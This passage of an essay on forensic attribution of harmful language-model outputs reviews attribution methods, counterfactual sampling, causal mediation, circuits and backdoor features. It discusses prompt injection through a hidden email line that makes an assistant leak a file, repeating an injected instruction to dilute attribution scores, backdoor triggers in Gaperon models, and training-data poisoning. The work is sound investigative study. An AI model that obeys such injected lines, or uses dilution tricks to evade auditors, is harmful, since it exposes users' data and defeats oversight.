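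The methods give different scores to repeated instructions. Suppose five identical instructions are each enough to cause the harm. Each copy scores 0 with leave-one-out, 1 with single-part scoring, and 1/5 with Shapley values. In a linear fit over all combinations, each scores 1/16 because it makes a difference only when the other four are absent. An attacker who repeats an instruction 50 times reduces each copy's Shapley value to 0.02, so an investigator who ignores scores below 0.1 would miss them all. If she treats the copies as one part, that part scores 1, but she has to find them first, which is harder when the wording varies. An automatic search by Yuan and colleagues closed 78 percent of the gap between hiding one location and hiding all the known ones.

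In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue that repetition shouldn't earn any credit. Their method, RISE, scores a part by how much it reveals about the output to someone who already knows the rest of the prompt. Their example is a person who asks the way to a café and gets the same directions twice. In their view, the first set deserves the credit and the second almost none. But their formula gives both sets 0, since each is redundant once the other is known. If a harmful instruction were repeated in the same way, RISE wouldn't attribute the output to either copy.

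### Outputs the model could have produced anyway

Some answers were still correct with every copy hidden, possibly because the model already knew them. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by training three open models on a set of cybersecurity documents. They asked questions with six supporting passages, three from those documents and three from outside the training set, and compared the scores before and after training.

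The rankings changed considerably. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 for the four methods tested, which included ContextCite and TracLLM. Scores from the methods that track the output's probability generally fell after training. A low score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant, or that it is relevant but the model can now produce the output without it. If a chatbot learned a poison recipe in training, a document containing the recipe may score close to 0 even though it matches the reply word for word.

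Trinh and colleagues treat the changing ranks as a defect, which is right if readers take the score to measure whether a passage supports the answer. But a score meant to predict the effect of removing the passage from this model's prompt should change when the model learns the material.

They also tried to use the scores to tell the two kinds of passage apart. The best method was right 52 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing, and changing the cut-off didn't help. The test is limited because its labels record whether a passage came from the training documents, not which source the model used for its answer. Still, an investigator can't use these scores to work out how much of a harmful output is due to the prompt and how much to the model's training.

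### The impossibility theorem

Averaged scores can be the same for two prompts even when deleting a part affects them differently. Suppose two prompts have two parts each. In the first, the harm requires both parts, and in the second, either part is enough. Shapley values and the linear fit give every part 1/2 in both prompts, but deleting one part prevents the harm only in the first.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much broader result of this kind. It concerns methods with two properties that many people consider desirable:

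- **Complete.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data or a blank input.
- **Linear.** If the model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would have got alone.

SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Leave-one-out is not complete, since its scores for the poison prompt add up to 0 when the difference to explain is 1.

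The theorem also requires a rich class of models. For any way a model behaves near the input in question, the class must include models that behave the same way there and follow almost any simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The baseline must also include some inputs outside the neighbourhood under study.

Suppose someone wants to know whether raising a loan applicant's income slightly would raise or lower her chance of approval, and has only the attribution scores. Call the worst-case probability of recognising a model where it rises the sensitivity, and the worst-case probability of recognising one where it falls the specificity. The theorem says that for any rule based on the scores,

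$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no rule does better than a coin toss. The proof works by changing the model far away from the applicant, which changes the baseline average, and with it the score, but not the model's behaviour near her. A model can therefore be built with any combination of local behaviour and score. For example, a model where approval rises with income can have exactly the same score as one where it falls.

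"No better than random guessing" refers to the worst case over a whole class of models. The scores don't necessarily mislead half the time on a particular model, and they can be reliable for someone who knows much more about it, such as that it is linear. But when Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not on images.

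These were small networks, not language models, and the theorem is stated for features that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to features with more than a few possible values. The theorem doesn't directly apply to removing parts of a prompt, because each part has only two possible values, present or absent, but the two small prompts above show the same weakness.

### Testing the change directly

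The solution is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model to find out. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random trials this takes when the output can't change faster than the input. A tester might want to detect whether changing a feature by up to 5 percent can change the output by more than 1 percent. By their formula, five trials are enough for a 92 percent chance of detecting it. For ten features that vary together, she would need roughly 20,000 trials.

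Prompts are often easier, because the investigator usually has a specific change in mind and can make it and run the model again, as she did with the poison prompt. Attribution scores can still help her choose what to remove. In one set of tests with three planted copies, the attack worked 77 percent of the time. Removing the five passages that TracLLM picked reduced this to 3 percent, and that drop is much better evidence than the scores used to pick them.

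Direct tests become expensive when everything is a suspect. Leave-one-out for every token in a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes 100,000 runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, show that far fewer can be enough. They imagine a dial for each token that turns it gradually off, and assume that the output responds smoothly to the dials, with the joint effects of many tokens fading quickly. They call this stability. The number of runs needed to estimate every leave-one-out score to within about $\varepsilon$ is then proportional to

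$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

The length of the prompt doesn't appear in this formula. Stability limits the combined effect of all the tokens, so only a limited number can have effects that are hard to estimate. The algorithm tests those exactly. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method that gets its information through the same kind of run can do better by more than a constant factor.

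Each of these runs takes more computation than an ordinary one and requires access to the model's internals. The experiments used a small retrieval task and a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. The model's behaviour was consistent with the stability assumption, but a trigger that works only when many tokens appear together might violate it. Even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out scores would give 0, 0, 0 for the poison prompt.

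### Deleting a part or replacing it

Every removal also involves a decision about what to leave in the gap. In the poison prompt, deleting the request leaves a role-play that leads to a harmless story. Suppose the investigator replaces the request with "Please continue" instead, and the poisoner goes on to explain his recipe without being asked for it. The role-play no longer needs the request, so the rule becomes

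$$\text{harm} = A \vee C$$

and the Shapley values change from 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 to 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The request has lost all its credit and the role-play has tripled its own, although the original prompt and the model are the same as before. "Please continue" looked neutral, but to the chatbot it was another request.

Deleting part of a prompt also makes the prompt shorter, which can itself change the output. Wang, Geng and colleagues suspect that changes in length are one reason removal methods did worse than theirs. Say a prompt leads to working attack code 60 percent of the time, and deleting a long, irrelevant report raises this to 75 percent because the model performs better with less text. Leave-one-out gives the report a score of −15 points, as if it had helped prevent the attack. Replacing the report with neutral text of the same length might leave the rate at 60 percent, for a score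 of 0. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by removing a clean passage for every malicious one they added.

Bilodeau and colleagues found a similar effect in their tests of integrated gradients, which needs a baseline input to stand for "nothing". Setting every feature to its average generally gave worse results than setting every feature to its minimum. Both often did about as well as guessing, and the researchers saw no way to know the right baseline in advance without knowing a lot about the data and the model.

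Whether to delete or replace the suspected text depends on the claim being tested. If the investigator suspects that a stranger's email caused a leak, she should delete the email and compare the results with and without it. If she suspects one line in an email that belonged there anyway, she should keep the email and replace that line with an ordinary one. Trying several replacements takes little work, and if they all give the same result as deletion, the choice doesn't matter. Otherwise, her score holds only for the replacement she used, and she has to say which one.

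## What can be said of a single incident when outputs are random?

Suppose the investigator of the email leak deletes the hidden line that asked for the customer's file, leaves the rest of the prompt alone, and runs both versions many times. The assistant leaks the file in 30 percent of runs with the line and 10 percent without it. (The numbers are invented.) The line triples the risk, which is what an engineer needs to know. But the customer wants to know whether his file would have stayed private on the day it leaked if the line hadn't been there.

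Rerunning the prompt with the line deleted doesn't show whether that line caused the leak, because every run makes new random draws. If one run doesn't leak, the deletion may have made the difference, or the draws may just have come out differently, since the unedited prompt is also harmless in 70 percent of runs. More reruns would only give a better estimate of the leak rate without the line.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

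Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) applies them to text generation. The first, association, concerns patterns in what has already happened. Leaks might be more common in the company's logs when a prompt contains a hidden line, but perhaps only because attackers target busy inboxes, where the assistant makes more mistakes anyway. The second, intervention, concerns what happens when someone changes something, as the investigator did when she deleted the line. The third, the counterfactual, concerns what would have happened on a past occasion if something had been different.

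Her experiment rules out the explanation about busy inboxes, because the two prompts differ only in the line. But it doesn't reach the third level, counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues write that interventions "only allow us to sample unrelated new observations". Two causal models can predict the same result for every possible experiment and still differ on what would have happened on a particular occasion.

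### The probability of necessity

The customer's question has a standard numerical form. The probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome which did happen would not have happened without a given factor:

$$PN = P(Y_0 = 0 \mid X = 1,\ Y = 1)$$

Here $X = 1$ means the part was in the prompt, $Y = 1$ means the harm occurred, and $Y_0$ is what the outcome would have been without the part.

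Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, worked out how much an experiment can reveal about this number. If the harm rate is $p_1$ with the part and $p_0$ without it, then

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}\right) \le PN \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{1 - p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

For the email assistant, $p_1 = 0.30$ and $p_0 = 0.10$. The lower limit is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. The upper limit is 1, because 0.90/0.30 is more than 1.

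The reasoning is the same as for Ann's aspirin. Out of 100 imagined occasions like the incident, the assistant leaks on 30 with the line and on 10 without it. The line was necessary for 20 of the 30 leaks if those 10 occasions are all among the 30, and for all 30 if none of them are, so the probability of necessity lies between 0.67 and 1. The upper limit falls below 1 only when the two rates add up to more than 100 percent. With rates of 80 and 50 percent, the assistant must leak both with and without the line on at least 30 occasions, so the probability lies between 0.38 and 0.63.

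Tian and Pearl prove that no number of runs can narrow these limits without further assumptions. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) still starts from the same limits and narrows them using partial knowledge of the causal structure.

If we assume that adding the line never prevents a leak that would otherwise have happened, the 10 occasions must all be among the 30, and the probability of necessity is exactly 0.67. Epidemiologists often report $(p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ as the probability that an exposure caused a disease. Tian and Pearl point out that this is correct only under this assumption, and only if nothing else distorts the comparison. Without the assumption, the formula gives the minimum probability.

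Courts have often held a party responsible when an exposure more than doubles the risk, because the minimum probability of necessity is then above one half. The hidden line triples the risk, so it meets this standard. A part of the prompt that raised the rate from 10 to 15 percent would not, although its probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.

### Keeping the random numbers fixed

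The missing information in Ann's case was presumably something about her body. For a language model, it includes the random numbers the software used to choose each token. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, propose keeping those numbers fixed and changing only the text. Ravfogel and colleagues developed the same idea independently, although their experiments change the model rather than the prompt.

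Both groups use a way of drawing tokens called Gumbel-max. The software gives each token $w$ a random number $U_w$, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_w \big[\log P(w) + U_w\big]$$

The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token comes up exactly as often as it would under ordinary sampling. One way to produce them is to draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute $-\log(-\log u)$.

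The leak can be treated as a single yes-or-no choice. With the hidden line, "leak" has a probability of 0.30 and "don't leak" has 0.70. Their logarithms are −1.20 and −0.36, so the assistant leaks only if the Gumbel number for "leak" is higher than the one for "don't leak" by at least 0.85. Without the line, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90, and it must be higher by at least 2.20. The chance that one Gumbel number beats another by more than $d$ is $1/(1+e^d)$, which gives 0.30 and 0.10, matching the original probabilities of a leak.

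Any lead above 2.20 is also above 0.85. Every draw that would cause a leak without the line would therefore also cause one with it, and a third of the leaks would have happened anyway:

$$PN = 1 - \frac{0.10}{0.30} = 0.67$$

If the company's software had used this method and saved its random numbers, the investigator wouldn't need a probability. With a lead of 3, the file would have leaked even without the line, and with a lead of 1.5, it wouldn't have. Saving the numbers takes little storage. Chatzi and colleagues store only the state of the random-number generator at each token and recompute the noise from it. One of several technical obstacles to an exact replay is that reusing the original seed isn't enough if the edited text has a different length.

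If nobody saved the random numbers, an algorithm by Ravfogel and colleagues can draw noise at random from all the noise that would have produced the observed text, then use it to generate the counterfactual text. Repeating this many times for the leak would give 0.67 again. The algorithm requires the model's token probabilities, which an outsider may not have.

### Drawing again

Sander Beckers, a researcher on causation at University College London, argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) that an investigator who wants to know what a model might have written in reply to another prompt should simply give it that prompt. No more elaborate method is needed, in his view, because the original output carries no information about the new one.

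On this account, the probability that the file would have stayed private without the line is the ordinary probability that it stays private without the line:

$$PN = 1 - p_0 = 1 - 0.10 = 0.90$$

Beckers derives this from a general theory he introduced in *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024), which treats chance as a real feature of a system. From what happened, we can learn how the system behaved in the actual circumstances, but not how its random events would have turned out in different ones. Every token of an answer depends on the whole prompt, so any change to the prompt changes the circumstances for every token.

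Pearl and Dawid have long disagreed about randomness. Pearl treats it as ignorance of hidden details that would settle every outcome if known. Dawid doubts that such details always exist, and considers counterfactuals meaningless where they don't. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, proposes a compromise in which counterfactuals have definite probabilities even if there are no hidden details. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, reached an equivalent theory by a different route. Its main assumption is that outcomes under different conditions are independent, which they consider reasonable when one can observe everything that directly influences the outcome.

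Beckers also cites an example from Gelman and Mikhaeil. A person can play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun, each loaded with one bullet. If she picks the six-chamber gun and dies, the probability that the other gun would have killed her is still 1/7, because spinning it would have been a separate random event.

A bet on a coin suggests the opposite answer. Someone who calls tails and sees heads will say she would have won by calling heads, because her call doesn't affect the coin. Whether to hold the random numbers fixed depends on whether editing a prompt is more like changing a bet or changing guns.

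### Why the data cannot choose

Both answers lie within Tian and Pearl's limits and fit the experiment perfectly. The table shows how each account divides the 100 imagined occasions, and the division that gives the upper limit.

| What the assistant would do | Fixed noise | Drawing again | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak with or without the line | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Leak only with the line | 20 | 27 | 30 |
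| Leak only without the line | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Never leak | 70 | 63 | 60 |
| Probability of necessity | 20/30 = 0.67 | 27/30 = 0.90 | 30/30 = 1 |

In every column, 30 occasions lead to a leak with the line and 10 without it. An investigator can observe only those two totals, because a second run with independent random draws is not the same occasion. A million more runs would make the totals more precise but would not rule out any of the three columns.

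The choice between fixing the noise and drawing again sometimes makes little difference. If the assistant leaked in only 0.1 percent of runs without the line, fixed noise would give 0.997 and drawing again would give 0.999. If it always leaked with the line, both accounts would give exactly $1 - p_0$. The two accounts differ most when the harm is fairly common without the suspected part of the prompt and far from certain with it.

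### The case for each account

The main argument for Gumbel-max is its counterfactual stability, which means that a different token can replace the original only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that picks "A" when "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" has 0.4. If an edit raises "A" to 0.7 and lowers "B" to 0.3, the model should still pick "A", since the edit only made "A" more likely. Drawing again would give "B" 30 percent of the time.

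Stability also keeps texts similar. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With fresh noise, the story diverged within a few words. With the original noise, it stayed the same for longer, but the captain eventually wished for her lost love instead of reaching for the treasure. In tests on 2,000 questions, reusing the original noise also produced text closer to the original than fresh noise did. The method therefore works as its designers intended, but these tests can't establish that the similar text is what the model would have written.

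Beckers objects that favouring similar outputs reflects a preference about the answer, which is useful for some purposes and harmful for others. Finding the part of a prompt that changed the outcome means looking for small edits with large effects, and a method biased towards similar outputs makes those harder to find. He accepts that shared noise has other uses, such as comparing several models with fewer runs.

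He also argues that Gumbel-max imposes more than stability. In one of his examples, a model has three possible replies with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and gives the second. Under a different prompt, that reply would be impossible and the other two would have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Stability rules out neither reply, yet Gumbel-max shifts their probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers sees nothing in the original reply that could justify the shift.

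Both groups admit that Gumbel-max is a modeling choice. Chatzi and colleagues note that other samplers would produce the same token probabilities but different counterfactuals. They also note that the common practice of excluding unlikely tokens removes the guarantee of stability. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice mainly by its simplicity and the long use of similar models in research on human decisions.

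Using the software's actual sampler doesn't remove the arbitrariness. A common sampler lists the tokens in a fixed order, draws a number between 0 and 1, and picks the token at which the running total of probabilities passes that number. Suppose the probabilities that the assistant refuses, leaks or asks for confirmation are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35 with the hidden line, and 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20 without it. In that order, the assistant leaks on numbers from 0.35 to 0.65 with the line and from 0.70 to 0.80 without it. The ranges don't overlap, so the line was necessary for every leak. If "leak" comes first in the list, the ranges are 0 to 0.30 and 0 to 0.10, and the probability of necessity falls from 1 to 0.67. The result depends on the order of the vocabulary list, which is a poor basis for a verdict about an attacker.

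Beckers similarly points out that if the software takes its seed from the clock, what the model would have written in reply to another prompt may be entirely different on Tuesday and on Wednesday. He regards the seed as an implementation detail, which users of a random program are meant to ignore. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can also use his account, whereas holding the noise fixed requires control of the sampler or access to the token probabilities.

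But the random numbers influenced the output, and if a company has saved them, it seems odd to leave them out of an account of that particular run. Beckers ignores them because of what the model is meant to be, but that may matter less to a customer who wants to know what happened to his file.

Drawing again can also make an irrelevant edit look like a cause. Suppose the investigator changes a comma and the prompt still leaks 30 percent of the time. On Beckers's account, there is a 70 percent chance that the file would have stayed private with the edited prompt. A court that asked only whether the file would more likely than not have stayed private would have to count the comma as a cause. With fixed noise, an edit that leaves the probabilities unchanged has a probability of necessity of 0. Most of the 0.90 for the hidden line therefore reflects an unlucky original draw, and an investigator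 who reports it should compare it with the 0.70 for an irrelevant edit.

Beckers suggests that anyone who wants stability can add it to his account without fixing any noise, by excluding the replies that stability rules out and rescaling the rest. This works poorly for the email assistant. After a leak, stability rules out nothing, so the answer is still 0.90. After a harmless run with the line, it rules out a leak without the line. This implies only 3 leaks over 100 occasions without the line, although the experiment found a rate of 10 percent. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) require any sound method to reproduce the experimental rates when averaged over occasions. Gumbel-max and plain resampling meet this requirement, but resampling with added stability does not.

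### Comparing meanings instead of tokens

A real leak involves many tokens, and keeping the noise fixed for each one can favor the same token even when its meaning has changed. Pona and colleagues imagine an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. They then consider what the agent would have done if it had met a lion and option 2 had meant facing the animal. Fixed noise again makes the token "2" more likely, so this method predicts that a cautious agent would turn reckless.

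The abstract counterfactuals method first labels the action by its meaning, such as "cautious". It then works out what noise could have led to that meaning, and uses this noise to estimate how likely each meaning would be in a new situation. Finally, it favours actions with the likelier meanings, so an agent that hid from a bear would probably avoid a lion too. The method needs only samples from the model, though it may need many.

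In one test, the researchers altered GPT-2 XL, an older open model, to write biographies of women instead of men, and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same. The most probable profession changed in 4 percent of cases with abstract counterfactuals and 40 percent with fixed noise for each token. When they changed the last token of Reddit comments, the emotion of the continuation changed in 2 percent of cases with abstract counterfactuals and 32 percent with fixed noise.

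These results show that the method preserves the meanings specified for it. An investigator still has to choose those meanings, and the choice can affect the verdict on an incident. They might label the email assistant's action "leaked the file" or "obeyed an instruction in an email". With the hidden line gone, there is no instruction to obey, so the two labels carry different things over to the imagined run. The method also reuses noise, so it doesn't settle the dispute with Beckers.

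In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) extend fixed noise to agents that act on the world. They study an agent that configures a mobile phone network and reports on the result. To estimate what would have happened after a different request, they reuse the agent's noise, infer the network's random conditions from its recorded behaviour, and replay the episode in a simulator. Their estimates of network speed had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the new request afresh on the emulated network that stood in for the real one.

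This comparison can't count against Beckers, because Farzaneh and colleagues define the true counterfactual as a rerun with the same random seed, which gives an obvious advantage to a method that reuses the random conditions. Their work does show that an agent's surroundings pose the same problem as its sampler. Even an investigator who had a record of all the assistant's random numbers would have to decide whether to hold fixed the mail server's delays and the other messages arriving that morning.

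## Can the model's internals or its own explanation single out the cause?

Every test so far has involved changing the prompt and observing the output. On the poison prompt, those tests couldn't show whether the hidden instruction worked alongside the role-play or caused the output before the role-play could. Someone with the model's weights can also record every number the model computes while producing its answer, and it seems reasonable to hope that this record contains the explanation.

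The record of the model's internal states is complete, and the hidden states at every position are enough to recover the exact prompt. This completeness is part of the difficulty in singling out a cause, because the record contains traces of every passage, including those that made no difference to the output.

### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

Few of the numbers in a hidden state mean anything to a human reader. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each hidden state $x$ as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

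$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the pattern for feature $j$, and $h_j$ is how strongly that feature is active. For any one token, nearly all the $h_j$ are zero, so a researcher can look at the few active features and check which texts activate them. She can also switch a feature off by setting $h_j$ to zero, or on by adding a multiple of $d_j$ to the hidden state.

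*LLM Forensics* describes both interventions on Gaperon, a family of English-French models with harmless backdoors. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue an English prompt in French, and a similar phrase makes them continue in German. The researchers looked for features that were active at the end of a trigger phrase but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. The translation requests help exclude features that are merely associated with French.

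In layer 15 of the model with 8 billion weights, the researchers found features that picked out triggered prompts perfectly or almost perfectly. These features appeared in the output of attention, which moves information between tokens; in the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately; and in the residual stream, the running total to which both add their results.

Far fewer features controlled the output than detected the trigger. Switching on one attention feature with a perfect detection score produced French on only 1 percent of ordinary English prompts, and switching off the selected attention features had no effect on the backdoor. Switching on a feature in the residual stream produced French 89 percent of the time, and switching off the selected features there cut French output after the trigger from 82 percent to 3 percent.

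Switching off features in the residual stream cut the German trigger's success rate from 92 percent to zero, so together the features were necessary for the German output. But in tests of each layer, switching on a single feature never produced German on more than 1 percent of ordinary prompts, so no single feature was sufficient. The rate may have been this low because German made up less than 1 percent of the training text.

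A classifier trained on a network's hidden states can work even if the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that classifiers trained on the hidden states of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights.

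An auditor usually doesn't know the trigger. When the researchers trained the Gaperon dictionaries on text without triggers, they still found features that made the model write French (91 percent) or German (93 percent). But the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the hidden state had already broken the backdoor in those runs, so they couldn't test whether switching the features off would stop it. They conclude that connecting a trigger to its behaviour still requires examples that contain the trigger.

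### Why the effect sits at the end of the prompt

Harmful output without a planted trigger is a harder case. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, studied it in six small models using causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through a given component. They took pairs of prompts that differ in a few words, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. They ran both, then ran the harmful prompt again with one component's activity copied from the harmless run. If $P_{\text{harm}}$, $P_{\text{safe}}$ and $P_{\text{swap}}$ are the next-token probabilities in the three runs, the component's indirect effect is

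$$|P_{\text{harm}} - P_{\text{safe}}| - |P_{\text{swap}} - P_{\text{safe}}|$$

where the bars mean the sum of the differences over the whole vocabulary. If the two prompts start 1.2 apart and the swap brings them to within 0.9, the effect is 0.3.

The largest effects came from late layers, and from MLPs rather than attention. Ganguli and Moraffah also divided each prompt into quarters, and the last quarter had by far the largest effect. They suggest this is because phrases that change a request's meaning, such as "in a video game", can come at the end.

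There are more mundane explanations. In several of the sample pairs, the words that differ come at the end. The two tutorial prompts, for example, have the same words until "bomb" and "book", and because later tokens can't affect earlier hidden states, their hidden states are also identical up to that point. Swapping identical states has no effect, however the model uses the rest of the sentence.

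The architecture also shifts the effect towards the end of the prompt. The next token's probabilities come from the hidden state at the last position alone, so text elsewhere can matter only if attention carries information from it to that position. The later the layer, the more of the effect has to be there. The data fit this account, since the middle of the prompt had more effect in the early layers than in the late ones, though never much. Ganguli and Moraffah's term for the pattern, "information localization", describes it well, but the pattern doesn't show which words caused the output. Rewording the request so that "bomb" comes first would help to test whether the effect in the late layers depends on the word or on its position. If that effect stayed at the end, it would show where information gathers.

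"Bomb" and "book" also differ in ways other than harmfulness, so the same experiment with "book" and "cake" might also find large effects in the late layers. In the worked example, one swap changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter", and neither token looks like the start of a refusal or of instructions.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows that the measured effect of changing neurons can depend heavily on which values replace the originals. He picked 12 neurons in a small model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 percent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions made almost no difference. The model needed them to be active, but they seemed to carry no information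 about the particular question.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour when researchers disable the rest. If each behaviour had only one circuit, finding it would settle how the model got from the prompt to the output.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that did this perfectly. Each circuit could be consistently read as a series of logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, which gave more than 45,000 explanations in total. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several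 tasks at once reduced the number, so there was some reason to hope that language models, which do many things with the same weights, would be less ambiguous.

Later work gives little support to that hope. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences like "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name, and penalised the search for reusing connections. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that always chose the right name but shared only 96 connections. They also found a circuit of three connections, and after removing any one of the three, they could still find other circuits that worked well. The task is easy, since a circuit only has to rank the right name above one wrong name, and guessing succeeds half the time. A long harmful answer might have fewer circuits.

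Researchers disagree about whether different circuits are different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models on a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found with one set of words also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits performed at least 99 percent as well as they did. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuit search picks one of many interchangeable versions of the same computation.

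Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found the opposite in GPT-2 on the task with the names. He varied the choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable the rest of the model and how to score the result. The median pair of resulting circuits shared 4 percent of their connections, and their behaviour agreed barely more than expected by chance. He then turned each circuit into the kind of statement about a system's logic that the EU's AI Act requires. The statements differed for 73 percent of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers.

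Both results could be right, because Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed while Mahale varied it. Mahale's result is more worrying for a court, where opposing experts choose their own methods. Circuits still have some value, though, since those of the same size agreed with each other more than random circuits did.

Yavuz tested every combination of a group of neurons, much as the investigator did with the parts of the poison prompt. Asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, his models answer "Scar". He copied the activity of 12 neurons from a simpler question, to which the answer is "Simba", and the models now preferred "Simba". Depending on the model, four to eight of the 12 were enough. Over 28 cases of this kind, 17 had two sets of neurons with no member in common that could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model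 had been less sure of its answer, but in only 4 of the other 13. (Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.)

Most circuits describe how a model performs a whole task, so they may not explain the single output involved in an incident. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may handle different examples of one task through different mechanisms. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of individual neurons vary from example to example, while circuits made of larger components are much the same even for unrelated tasks.

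None of this rules out a unique cause in the prompt. Many circuits could carry information from the same hidden line, and deleting that line would stop them all. But an investigator who has found one circuit doesn't know whether another leads back to a different passage.

### Causes in the training data

The explanation may also lie outside the prompt, in the training data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, trained three chat models on ordinary examples mixed with a few poisoned ones, then tried to trace bad outputs back to the poisoned examples. For each training example and each bad output, their method records the hidden state at the end of the prompt and the direction in which changing that state would make the start of the response more likely. It then ranks the training examples by how closely their states and directions match those of the bad output.

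On average, at least 98 of the 100 top-ranked examples were poisoned, both for harmful answers and for a backdoor. The best earlier method found 43 to 56 for harmful answers and at most 10 for the backdoor. But the ranking measures similarity, which makes it easy to find planted examples that closely resemble the bad output. It doesn't show what the model would have done without a particular example. There were hundreds of poisoned examples, so removing any one would probably have changed little, just as removing one of five identical instructions from a prompt changes little.

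A simpler comparison in the same paper provides stronger causal evidence. The backdoor trigger worked in more than 99 percent of tests on the poisoned models and never on models trained on clean data. Someone who had only a poisoned model could delete the trigger, see the behaviour stop, and correctly call the trigger a but-for cause. But the poisoned training data as a whole was also a but-for cause, and no edit to the prompt would have revealed that.

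### Asking the model

Asking the model why it did something is much easier than examining its internals, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, without access to information about how the answer came about. The explanation can also vary from run to run.

A model's explanation is easy to check when it names a change to the input that would have altered the answer, because an investigator can make that change and run the model again. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models this way in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. In one task, the model guessed from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected its guesses for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each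 one.

When asked for any change that would alter the guess, the models made suggestions that worked 97 percent of the time on average. When asked for the smallest such change, their suggestions worked 36 percent of the time, because the models usually changed too little. Across this task and two others, no model found the smallest change in more than 32 percent of cases.

The suggestions that worked were often trivial. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 described the largest house in the data 46 percent of the time. That answer is correct but not very helpful, just as it wouldn't help much to learn that the email assistant wouldn't have leaked the file if the inbox had been empty.

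Larger models seem better at finding an edit that changes their own judgement. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models judge film reviews and pairs of sentences, then edit each text as little as possible to change that judgement. Each doubling of model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but their test was harder. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original without knowing the smallest edit that would have worked. Neither group tested the strongest current models.

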